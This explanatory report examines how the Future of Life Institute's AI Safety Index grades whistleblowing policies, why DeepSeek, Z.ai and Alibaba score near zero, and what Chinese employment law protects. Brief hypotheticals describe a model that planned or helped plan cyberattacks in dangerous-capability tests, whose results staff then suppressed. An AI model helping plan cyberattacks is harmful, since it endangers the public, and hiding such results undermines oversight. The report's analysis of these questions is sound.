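# Whistleblowing Criteria in AI Safety Indices and Chinese AI Companies

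## Background: whistleblowing, safety indices and the Chinese companies they grade

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger that one learned about through work. Employees at companies that build advanced AI may know about a worrying test result or a skipped safeguard long before any regulator does. Groups that compare AI developers on safety therefore grade them partly on how they treat staff who speak up, and Chinese developers score at or near zero on these criteria. The low scores could reflect neglect inside the companies, Chinese law that limits what employees may say, or a habit of not publishing internal rules.

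### The OpenAI exit agreements

The attention to employment contracts goes back largely to a dispute at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, in the spring of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams, resigned that April. On 11 May he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that refusing to sign the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff had cost him equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Press estimates of the equity's value ranged from $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people in the industry who want to flag risks.

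The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. According to the passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The US lawmakers Warren and Trahan later wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had used such clauses "routinely".

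OpenAI backed down within days. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the equity terms, although Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents showed him and other senior executives signing off on them. On 23 May the company told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat to cancel equity, as it says, the threat may have deterred former staff from speaking out. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people signed, and only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

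In July 2024 a co-founder of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged that its standard severance agreements had contained terms similar to OpenAI's. The co-founder said Anthropic had begun removing them on 1 June and would not enforce them. Such promises don't change the law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that any AI company could propose the same terms again, and that the prospect of a lawsuit can silence a former employee even if the company would probably lose. An index therefore has good reason to look for a written exception in the contract or policy itself and to give little weight to an executive's assurance.

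### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection would not help much because it covers illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

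They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with equity;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

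The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before going to the public. They claimed the right to speak publicly straight away only as long as no such process existed.

OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy later in 2024. A year later, it was still the only one of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to have done so. The index noted that OpenAI published it only after the press exposed the company's exit terms.

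### Terms

The European Union's whistleblower protection law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), sorts disclosures by who receives them. An internal report stays inside the company, a regulator report ("external reporting" in the Directive) goes to a state authority, and a public disclosure goes to the press or the public.

Legal protection usually weakens as reports go from the company to the authorities to the public. Under the Directive, an employee may go straight to an authority, though governments must encourage internal reports where the company can deal with the problem and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2025, would protect reports to officials and within the company, but Bullock and Arnold read it as not protecting disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. A country that refuses to protect leaks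 to journalists is therefore not an outlier on that point alone. The Directive also leaves national rules on classified information untouched, which matters for any comparison with Chinese secrecy law.

Laws also differ in what a protected report can be about. Many protect only reports of lawbreaking. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also protects certain employees of AI companies who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has not broken a rule.

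Retaliation is harm done to someone because they reported, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. The Directive counts omissions as well as acts, so a withheld promotion can also qualify. Under this definition, Kokotajlo's loss was arguably not retaliation, because he stood to lose his equity for refusing to sign a contract and had not yet reported anything. A rule against retaliation can therefore fail to cover a contract that discourages reporting in advance, so contracts need to be checked separately.

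A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal certain information, true or not, while a non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company that has published a safety report, and she knows of an unpublished test in which its model planned a damaging cyberattack. Her confidentiality agreement stops her from describing the test, but she can still tell a journalist that the published report is thin. A non-disparagement clause would forbid that remark too, even though it relies only on public information. Kokotajlo made the same distinction in his own case. He kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI but remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

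A whistleblowing policy is a company's written rules on what staff may report and to whom, how the company investigates reports, and how it protects the people who make them. A carve-out is an exception in a policy or contract that permits certain disclosures. A typical carve-out allows staff to report to a regulator despite any confidentiality agreement.

A grade for a published whistleblowing policy mainly shows what a company may publish, which is a separate matter from what its employees may lawfully disclose and whether they would be safe if they did. A company may be able to publish generous rules in a country where the law still forbids its staff to disclose much of what they know. An employee may also have a clear legal right to report and still lose her career for using it.

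### The Future of Life Institute's index

An AI safety index is a published comparison that grades AI developers' safety practices against common criteria. Several related projects are narrower. The non-profit SaferAI rates companies' written frameworks for managing severe risks, and a Stanford University centre has measured how much developers disclose about their models. The index most relevant to the Chinese companies comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. FLI published its first edition in late 2024. The fourth, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and covers nine companies.

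That edition has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, inside and outside the company |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use |
| Safety frameworks | Written rules for identifying and managing severe risks |
| Existential safety | Plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities |
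| Governance and accountability | Company structure and whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, risks, incidents and lobbying |

Three of the four governance indicators cover whistleblowing: how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

For the 2026 edition, FLI's staff gathered evidence from company documents, research papers and press reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Five companies replied, including Z.ai, the only one of the three Chinese companies to do so. A company that keeps its whistleblowing policy private can earn some credit for it only by answering the survey.

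Seven outside experts then assign the grades. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Not every expert grades every domain. For each domain they grade, experts decide how much weight each indicator deserves and give the company one letter grade, using fixed descriptions of what an A or a D requires. FLI converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, averages them within each domain, and averages the six domains for the overall score. One grade point in governance therefore moves a company's overall score by a sixth of a point. No formula connects a whistleblowing policy to the domain grade, so nobody can calculate in advance how much publishing one would add to a company's score.

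FLI acknowledges that its index relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose and that it cannot verify their claims, so bad practice and secrecy can be hard to tell apart. This problem is greater with Chinese companies. In the 2025 edition, FLI cautioned that it was scoring them on norms of self-governance and information-sharing that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that China already regulated advanced AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom had no comparable law on frontier systems.

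The 2026 edition tries to correct for this by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. The governance summary is a single sentence stating that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety. It omits Chinese employment law, secrecy law and the hotlines through which Chinese authorities take reports, all of which affect what a company could put in a whistleblowing policy and how an employee could use it.

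### The three Chinese companies

DeepSeek is a privately held company in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with backing from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. FLI graded it in mid-2025 under its old name, Zhipu AI. Alibaba Cloud, which develops the Qwen models, is not listed separately, but shares of its parent, Alibaba Group, trade in New York and Hong Kong.

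Whether a company is listed matters because stock exchanges impose governance and disclosure rules that don't apply to private companies. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the leaderboard FLI consulted in April 2026, but FLI kept the company in the index for one more edition in recognition of its continuing research. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the selection date.

### Chinese legal sources and authorities

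The authority of a Chinese legal rule depends on who issued it. The Constitution ranks highest, but courts do not ordinarily apply it directly to decide disputes. Statutes, passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, rank next and include the main rules on employment, defamation, state secrets and data security. An article in a statute may protect an employee even if their company has no whistleblowing policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which must not conflict with statutes. Individual ministries issue more detailed rules, which rank below those regulations and make up much of China's AI regulation, including the 2023 measures on generative AI services. The Supreme People's Court publishes interpretations of how to apply statutes, and judges follow them in deciding cases. Scholars' drafts, such as the model AI laws that Chinese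 academics have circulated, have no legal force, so a whistleblower clause in one does not protect anyone, though it can show which ideas are being discussed.

An engineer with a safety concern could have reason to approach several of these Chinese authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, personal data and public-facing generative AI, and is the closest thing the country has to a lead AI regulator. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecommunications and software companies. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security handles counter-espionage. Labour authorities inspect workplaces, and most employment disputes go to local arbitration commissions before a court can hear them. The authority best placed to understand a dangerous model has no particular responsibility for protecting the engineer's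 job.

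## What the whistleblowing criteria measure and how Chinese companies scored

In July 2026, FLI rated the quality of nine AI companies' whistleblowing policies on a scale from 0 to 10. Anthropic scored highest with 5.7, Alibaba received 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai received 0.0. Policy quality is the only one of FLI's three whistleblowing indicators with a numerical score. For the other two, policy transparency and reporting culture, FLI gives its expert reviewers written evidence to judge.

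### Policy transparency

For the transparency indicator, FLI looks for a document that anyone can open without paying or logging in. It should explain what staff may report, whom the policy protects, which channels exist, who oversees them, how the company investigates and what it promises about retaliation. FLI sorts companies into three tiers:

- **No transparency:** outsiders can read nothing about the policy.
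- **Fragments public:** outsiders can read parts of it, such as a passage in a code of conduct.
- **Full policy public:** outsiders can read the whole policy, including the procedures.

Within the top tier, FLI gives further recognition to companies whose policies do not depend on documents that outsiders cannot see. It also recognises companies that publish results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous and how much employees trust the system. Large companies such as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics. FLI's main argument for publishing policies is that a private policy can hide restrictive terms.

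By June 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks, but Anthropic told FLI that it also has a broader whistleblowing policy that remains internal.

In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) put Google and Meta in the middle tier because their published codes of conduct describe some reporting channels. It put DeepSeek and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in the lowest tier, and in 2026 it still found nothing public on whistleblowing from either company. Alibaba was not in the mid-2025 edition. Under its Code of Ethics, employees are supposed to take concerns to a compliance officer, so it would probably reach the middle tier by the same standard.

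FLI's criteria call for more publicity than existing rules do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary for developers to sign. As FLI summarises it, Measure 8.3 of the code gives examples of a healthy risk culture, which include telling workers about the whistleblower protection policy every year and making it readily available to them, for instance by publishing it on a website. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 require an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates for the person who used it, but the provisions FLI cites do not require a public document. A company could therefore satisfy those provisions and still fall short of FLI's top tier.

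### The 29 sub-indicators

For policy quality, FLI breaks a good whistleblowing policy into 29 sub-indicators and scores each from 0 to 10. Most come from three international references: ISO 37002, a 2021 standard for managing whistleblowing systems; guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC); and the EU's whistleblower Directive. FLI added others for problems specific to AI. The sub-indicators fall under five dimensions:

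| Dimension | What the sub-indicators look for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels, access and coverage | Protection for a wide range of people; a policy they can easily find; information on outside channels and rights; several internal channels; anonymous two-way contact; a channel run by an outside provider; a separate channel for reports about executives; a broad but clear scope | 8 |
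| Protections against retaliation | Confidentiality; protection for responsible public disclosure; a list of banned forms of retaliation; a year of monitoring after an investigation; exceptions to confidentiality and non-disparagement terms; protection for honest mistakes; protection for people who handle reports | 7 |
| Investigation | An impartial recipient; acknowledgement within seven days; feedback within three months; independent investigators with enough expertise and resources; a right of appeal | 5 |
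| System governance | Measures of effectiveness; rules on keeping and deleting data; secure records; training; outside certification | 5 |
| AI-specific provisions | Protection for reporting breaches of safety commitments; for reporting to outside AI safety bodies and regulators; for reporting deception or suppressed test results; for reporting poor risk management or cybersecurity | 4 |

The AI-specific provisions address the complaint in the Right to Warn letter that ordinary whistleblower protection covers only illegal acts. For example, a company might promise to test whether a model can help people make biological weapons, then release it without the test. The company may have broken no law, but an employee could still report the broken promise under a policy that covers safety commitments.

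In December 2025, one of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) AI-specific items described protection for reports to "dedicated AI safety bodies" and gave the British and American government institutes and other international regulators as examples. The 2026 wording refers to external AI safety bodies and regulators without naming any country's. A Chinese company could now more plausibly earn the points by protecting reports to a Chinese authority, though FLI has not had to decide such a case.

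Two other sub-indicators cover the disclosures that raise the hardest legal questions. Under the first, a company should protect employees who go to the media responsibly, either after internal and regulatory channels have failed or when the public faces imminent danger. Under the second, it should state explicitly that neither confidentiality agreements nor non-disparagement clauses can block safety-related whistleblowing. In mid-2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contained no such restrictions, yet it scored zero on this item in both later editions. FLI does not explain the zero, but the item's wording suggests that it wanted a written exception for whistleblowing even from companies without these restrictions.

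FLI built these criteria separately from the other AI scorecards it uses. It takes the structure of its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, whose four headings cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. None of the four is specifically about whistleblowing, although FLI describes the governance heading as including safety culture. FLI takes a record of companies' technical safety research from AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, last updated in September 2025.

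### How the score works

FLI prints an overall average for each company but not the formula. The printed averages are consistent with averaging the sub-indicators within each dimension, then averaging the five dimensions. OpenAI's dimension averages are about 8.4, 7.4, 5.6, 0 and 5.5, which gives 5.4, the score FLI printed. A simple average of all 29 sub-indicators would have given 5.8.

The dimensions count equally but contain different numbers of items, so some items are worth more than others. Full marks add 0.5 to the overall score for an AI-specific item, 0.4 for an item about investigation or system governance, and 0.29 or 0.25 for one about protections or reporting channels. Protection for disclosures to the media is therefore worth less than 0.3 of the ten available points, and Anthropic came first in 2026 despite scoring zero on it.

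FLI gives zero for any item on which it has no information. Z.ai's 0.0 could therefore mean that the company has no whistleblowing policy or that it has kept its policy private. The same is true of DeepSeek.

Alibaba is the only Chinese company with any points, and all of them come from the group's Code of Ethics:

| Dimension | Alibaba's sub-scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels, access and coverage | 2, 2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 7 | 1.63 |
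| Protections against retaliation | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.29 |
| Investigation | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| System governance | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 |
| AI-specific provisions | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 |

The five averages total 2.31, for a mean of 0.46, which FLI rounds to 0.5. Alibaba scored 7 for the range of matters employees may report, which covers breaches of the law, the Code and other group policies. It scored only 2 on the item about banned forms of retaliation, presumably because the Code forbids retaliation in general terms without listing examples. Nothing in its score reflects AI, since the Code is a general document for the whole group.

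### The companies' scores

FLI used the same 29 sub-indicators in December 2025, so the two editions can be compared. The earlier figures come from the Future of Life Institute's December scoring table and the later ones from the July 2026 edition:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Evidence FLI used in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | Survey |
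| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Survey from 2025 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | Code of Ethics |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.5 | Brief public statement |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | None found |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | None found |

Google had not published its policy but came second because it had described the policy in the survey. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the survey, which it had not done in December. Its biggest gain was in the AI-specific provisions, where its average rose from zero to 7.5. Part of that gain may be for rules that were not yet in force, since Meta told FLI it was still developing a protocol for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework. Disclosure can change a company's score a great deal, whether or not its treatment of employees has changed.

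The scores aren't precise enough to support fine comparisons. The two-step formula reproduces six of FLI's nine printed totals. Google's printed sub-scores give 5.8 instead of 5.6, apparently because of an error in the AI-specific provisions, where FLI lists an average of 9 for four scores of 10. xAI's sub-scores give 1.2, but its printed total is 1.0, the same as in December, so FLI may have revised some items without updating the total. Mistral's sub-scores give only 0.1. If they are right, Alibaba is ahead of Mistral, although the printed totals put the two level.

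FLI's interpretations also change between editions. OpenAI told FLI in both December and July that it accepted anonymous reports and used technical measures to protect the sender, but its score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0. FLI gives no reason. OpenAI had revised its policy in January 2026, and FLI may have found no evidence that investigators could write back to an anonymous reporter. The lower score reduced OpenAI's total by 0.25, which is more than the gap between OpenAI and Google. The gap between the American leaders and the three Chinese companies is far too large for such errors to explain.

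Even the highest-scoring companies did badly on what happens after someone makes a report. No company scored above zero for measuring whether its system works, for outside certification or for monitoring for retaliation after an investigation ends. Of the nine companies, only Meta earned any points for system governance, and those were for its training programme. A company that scored 5.7 therefore has a policy that lets employees report and promises to protect them, but there is little evidence of how well it keeps that promise.

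### What Z.ai and the others told FLI

The first question in the whistleblowing part of the Future of Life Institute's survey is whether the company has a policy that covers its staff working on advanced AI, and whether the public can read it. A company can answer that it has a public policy, a private one or none, or it can select "Prefer not to answer". Zhipu chose that last option in mid-2025, according to the survey responses the institute published. Under its new name, Z.ai, it gave the same reply in the survey for the December edition.

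In 2026 Z.ai selected "No changes since last year", an option that skips the remaining whistleblowing questions. Google selected it too, but had already described its policy in detail, while Z.ai had disclosed nothing for FLI to carry over. Across three editions, Z.ai has neither confirmed nor denied having a whistleblowing policy.

Z.ai answered other parts of the December survey, telling the Future of Life Institute that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, had tested its model for general safety problems. Its silence on whistleblowing was therefore a choice about that subject. Alibaba and DeepSeek returned no survey for either the December or the July edition.

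The scoring rules give a company little reason to stay silent, because missing information counts as zero and an unflattering answer cannot push the policy quality score lower than that. In mid-2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it did not accept anonymous reports, that management had to approve investigations and that it set no deadlines. It answered again for the December edition and scored 1.0, twice Alibaba's score. FLI was still using those answers in July 2026, after xAI had stopped replying.

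Not answering may have other advantages. FLI publishes all survey responses in full, so an answer becomes a public statement that employees, journalists and officials can hold against the company. The reviewers could also mark down a company for weak rules it had admitted to, even if those rules did not lower its policy quality score. Z.ai has not given a reason for skipping the questions.

Some of the questions would have been revealing. One asks whether the company's contracts contain confidentiality or non-disparagement terms that could deter someone from disclosing a safety risk. It allows four answers:

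- The contracts contain no such terms.
- The terms limit only public disclosure and leave internal and regulator reports unrestricted.
- The terms exist, but a written policy rules out enforcing them against disclosures about AI risk.
- The company enforces terms that may restrict such disclosures.

OpenAI told FLI that its confidentiality terms could affect some public disclosures and that its only non-disparagement clauses were mutual. None of the three Chinese companies has made a comparable statement, so their zeros on this item are not evidence of what their contracts contain.

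### Reporting culture

The reporting culture indicator is meant to assess how companies behave, because a company can have an excellent whistleblowing policy and still punish people who use it. FLI gathers evidence on past whistleblowing cases, leaks, resignations over safety, the use of confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, leaders' attitudes to dissent, and surveys of whether staff feel safe speaking up.

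Under FLI's description of best practice, a company should have a clear recent record of protecting people who report safety concerns and acting on what they say. It should have promised publicly not to enforce old confidentiality agreements on safety matters, and its leaders should have praised internal critics. At least one anonymised survey should show that 70 per cent or more of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. The company should have had no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. Leaks should be few because the company deals with problems internally. FLI asks reviewers to give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, so that companies benefit from reform.

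FLI's evidence on the nine companies consists mostly of reported disputes and includes no staff survey of this kind. Alibaba's entry describes a case from August 2021, when an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. She said the company had already ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager. In November it also fired the employee, accusing her of spreading false information and damaging its reputation, and it dismissed ten others who had publicised the case internally. An executive who had resigned over the scandal then sued her for defamation.

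The case did not involve AI, and it was nearly five years old when reviewers graded Alibaba. Under FLI's guidance, it should have carried half the weight of a recent case. Reviewers still cited it as evidence that Alibaba's conduct did not match its policy. It is relevant because it shows how the company treated someone who went public after using internal channels, but it is weak evidence of how Alibaba Cloud would treat an engineer with a safety concern today.

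FLI found no reports of whistleblowing, retaliation, contract disputes or leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Under FLI's description of best practice, few leaks and no retaliation cases would be good signs, but they could equally mean that employees are afraid to speak, that journalists have not heard from them or that small companies have had few serious disputes. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat the lack of reports. Some found too little to evaluate, while others noted that no incidents had been reported. FLI regards the absence of reported incidents as neither proof of accountability nor evidence of failure.

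The two Chinese companies did not benefit much from their clean records. Meta received a higher governance grade than either of them, even though it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

### Governance grades since December 2025

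Reviewers combine the three whistleblowing indicators with one on company structure to reach a grade for governance and accountability. The December grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the later ones from the July 2026 edition:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- |
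| Meta | D | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| xAI | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

All three Chinese companies fell, though the evidence about their whistleblowing practices had barely changed. Their policy quality scores were the same in both editions. The Future of Life Institute had already reported in December that it could find no public policy at any of the three, and it described Alibaba's Code of Ethics the same way then as in July. The 2021 case was also old evidence.

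xAI, a US company, also fell from D to F, although its policy quality score did not change. Of the five companies with a grade in the D range in December, Meta was the only one that had disclosed much more about its policy and the only one whose grade improved. Reviewers may have become less willing to give the benefit of the doubt to companies that disclose little. The panel had also lost two members and gained one, which may have affected the grades. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much either change contributed.

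A company can get an F even if some reviewers gave it a passing grade. FLI appears to round averages down, since xAI's overall score of 0.65 became an F rather than a D-, which starts at 0.7. If the same rule applies to each domain, a D means an average of at least 1.0 but below 1.3, and an F means anything below 0.7. Z.ai's drop from a D to an F in governance could then be between 0.3 and 1.3 points. Governance makes up a sixth of the overall score, so this drop would account for between 0.05 and 0.22 of the 0.24 points that Z.ai lost overall.

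It is also impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to whistleblowing, because reviewers choose their own weights. One reviewer could base most of the grade on whistleblowing and another could concentrate on company structure, where FLI describes all three Chinese companies simply as for-profit. The grade follows the policy quality score only loosely. In December Alibaba received a D+ and Meta a D, although Meta's policy had scored 2.2 and Alibaba's 0.5. In July Alibaba again received a higher grade than a company with a better policy score, xAI.

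FLI told Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in identical words to "establish and publicize a whistleblower policy", adding that they had no clear governance structure or reporting channel. That criticism is consistent with the lack of public evidence for DeepSeek and Z.ai, but it conflicts with FLI's own evidence on Alibaba, which describes a compliance officer who receives reports and a rule against retaliation.

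## Protection against retaliation in Chinese employment law

China has no general whistleblower law, but several provisions forbid retaliation against people who make particular kinds of report, and its employment law limits the reasons for which a company can dismiss any employee. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence summary for its reviewers, that China "does not have a regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers", is therefore only partly right.

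### How dismissal works

Most American companies can dismiss an employee for any reason that no law forbids. A Chinese company needs a reason that the law permits. The National People's Congress' *Labor Contract Law of China* (2012) lists those reasons, and Article 39 contains the ones that matter most here. It allows a company to dismiss an employee who:

- proves unsuitable for the job during probation;
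- seriously breaks the company's rules;
- causes the company major losses through serious neglect of duty or corruption;
- has a second job that seriously interferes with the first, or refuses to give it up when told to;
- obtained the contract by deception or coercion;
- is criminally liable for an offence.

A company that proves one of these grounds does not have to give the employee notice or severance pay. Articles 40 and 41 cover dismissals for reasons other than the employee's fault, such as long illness, continued incompetence after training, or large-scale redundancies. In those cases the company has to pay severance.

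The obvious ground for dismissing a whistleblower is a serious breach of company rules, because the company writes those rules and they may well forbid staff to discuss internal matters with outsiders. Article 4 limits this somewhat by requiring the company to discuss its disciplinary rules with staff, consult the trade union or staff representatives, and make sure employees know the rules. The law does not define a serious breach, so arbitrators and judges decide case by case.

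Decisions by Chinese arbitration panels and courts can be hard to predict. *完美反转!胜利不只属于阿里巴巴*, a commentary by the Chinese law firm Guantao, describes an Alibaba employee named Ding who took sick leave and travelled to Brazil. Alibaba dismissed Ding for giving false information. An arbitration panel and two courts found the dismissal unlawful because Alibaba's rules did not say where employees had to spend their sick leave. After four and a half years of litigation, the Beijing High People's Court reversed those rulings and held that Ding had broken both the company's rules and the duty of good faith. Guantao adds that Beijing courts usually hold employers strictly to their written rules, while guidance from Shanghai's high court allows a company to rely on general duties even when its rules do not cover the conduct. A whistleblower could therefore lose her job without breaking any specific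 rule.

The burden of proof helps the employee. Under Article 44 of a 2020 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, the employer has to prove its case when an employee disputes a dismissal or pay cut. A dismissed whistleblower does not have to show that the company acted out of revenge. However, the company only has to prove the misconduct it cites. If an engineer reports a danger and has also copied test files to her own laptop, the company could dismiss her for the copying, even if the report was its real reason and it had ignored colleagues who did the same. The EU's whistleblower Directive goes further. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the Directive presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had other, justified grounds.

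The trade union offers a weaker check. Article 43 requires the company to give the union its reasons before dismissing someone. The union can object if the dismissal would break the law or the contract. The company must consider the objection but does not need the union's consent.

An employee who wins can demand her job back under Article 48. If she doesn't want it, or if the contract can no longer continue, she gets twice the ordinary severance pay under Article 87. Ordinary severance is one month's salary for each year of service, but for high earners Article 47 caps the salary used at three times the local average and the service counted at 12 years.

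That cap can greatly reduce compensation for AI engineers. Suppose an engineer with four years' service earns 80,000 yuan a month in a city where the average is 12,000. Her compensation would be based on a monthly salary of only 36,000 yuan. Ordinary severance would be 144,000 yuan, and compensation for unlawful dismissal would be 288,000, less than four months of her actual pay. Either amount would be small for a large AI company. Reinstatement would be worth more to her, but she would have to return to the managers she had reported, possibly after years in court.

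A company can remove a whistleblower without dismissing them by declining to renew a fixed-term contract when it expires, although it has to pay ordinary severance. After two consecutive fixed-term contracts, employees can usually insist on a permanent one, so recent recruits take a greater risk by speaking up. Article 42 protects certain people from dismissal on no-fault grounds, including pregnant employees and long-serving staff close to retirement, but it does not mention whistleblowers.

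### Provisions that forbid retaliation

Six provisions deal with retaliation directly. Two are in the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). The other four are in its *Labor Law of the People's Republic of China* (1994), its *Law of the People's Republic of China on Work Safety* (2021), the Constitution, and the Food Safety Law, with one in each.

| Provision | Reports it covers | Conduct it forbids or punishes |
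|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 41 | Complaints to state bodies about unlawful acts or neglect of duty by state bodies and their officials | Suppressing the complaint or retaliating against the citizen who made it |
| Labour Law, Article 101 | Reports to the authorities, in the context of labour inspection | Retaliation by an employer, punishable by a fine or, if it amounts to a crime, by prosecution |
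| Work Safety Law, Article 54 | Criticism, reports and accusations about work safety at the employee's own workplace | Cutting the employee's pay or benefits, or ending the contract |
| Food Safety Law, Article 115 | Food-safety reports by employees about their own company | Ending or changing the employee's contract, or retaliating in any other way |
| Criminal Law, Article 254 | Complaints, petitions, criticism and accusations | Retaliation by an official of a state body who abuses public power, punishable by up to two years in prison, or seven in serious cases |
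| Criminal Law, Article 255 | Resistance by accountants and statisticians to breaches of the Accounting Law or the Statistics Law | Grave retaliation by the head of a company or other organisation, punishable by up to three years in prison |

The Constitution and Article 254 protect people mainly against the state. Article 41 of the Constitution, which courts rarely apply directly, concerns complaints about officials. Article 254 protects a broader group of people, including critics and petitioners, but only an official of a state body can commit the offence, so the chief executive of a private AI company cannot. A manager at a state-owned company probably falls outside the article too, since the company is not itself a state body.

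Article 255 applies to the heads of private companies and carries a prison sentence. Chinese lawmakers have thus been willing to criminalize retaliation by private employers where they wanted honest figures, but only to protect accountants and statisticians acting under the laws that the article names. An AI evaluator who refuses to alter test results does similar work in some respects but belongs to neither profession.

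The Food Safety Law is the closest to a modern whistleblower rule. It protects employees who report their own company and forbids the employer to retaliate by dismissing them, changing their contracts, or in other ways. An AI law could use almost the same wording. The Work Safety Law covers more industries but lists fewer forbidden forms of retaliation. An employer that excluded a whistleblower from meetings but did not change her contract, pay or benefits would not clearly violate Article 54 of that law.

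The scope of the Labour Law's protection is less clear. Article 101 forbids retaliation against people who report, but it does not specify what the report must be about. The same sentence also covers employers who obstruct labour inspectors, so the natural reading is that it protects reports about matters such as unpaid wages and illegal overtime. Article 32 of the Labour Contract Law allows employees to criticise or report working conditions that endanger their own life or health, and Article 79 allows anyone to report a breach of the law. Neither article specifies consequences for an employer that retaliates.

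Most of these provisions also give whistleblowers no separate remedy. A food worker dismissed for reporting her company could cite Article 115 to show that the dismissal was unlawful, but she would normally have to seek reinstatement or double severance like any other employee.

### An engineer who reports a falsified test

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in Hangzhou discovers that colleagues have falsified a dangerous-capability test. The model had helped the testers plan cyberattacks, and the team deleted those results before showing the report to management. She reports this to the Cyberspace Administration of China. A month later the company dismisses her for breaking its confidentiality rules.

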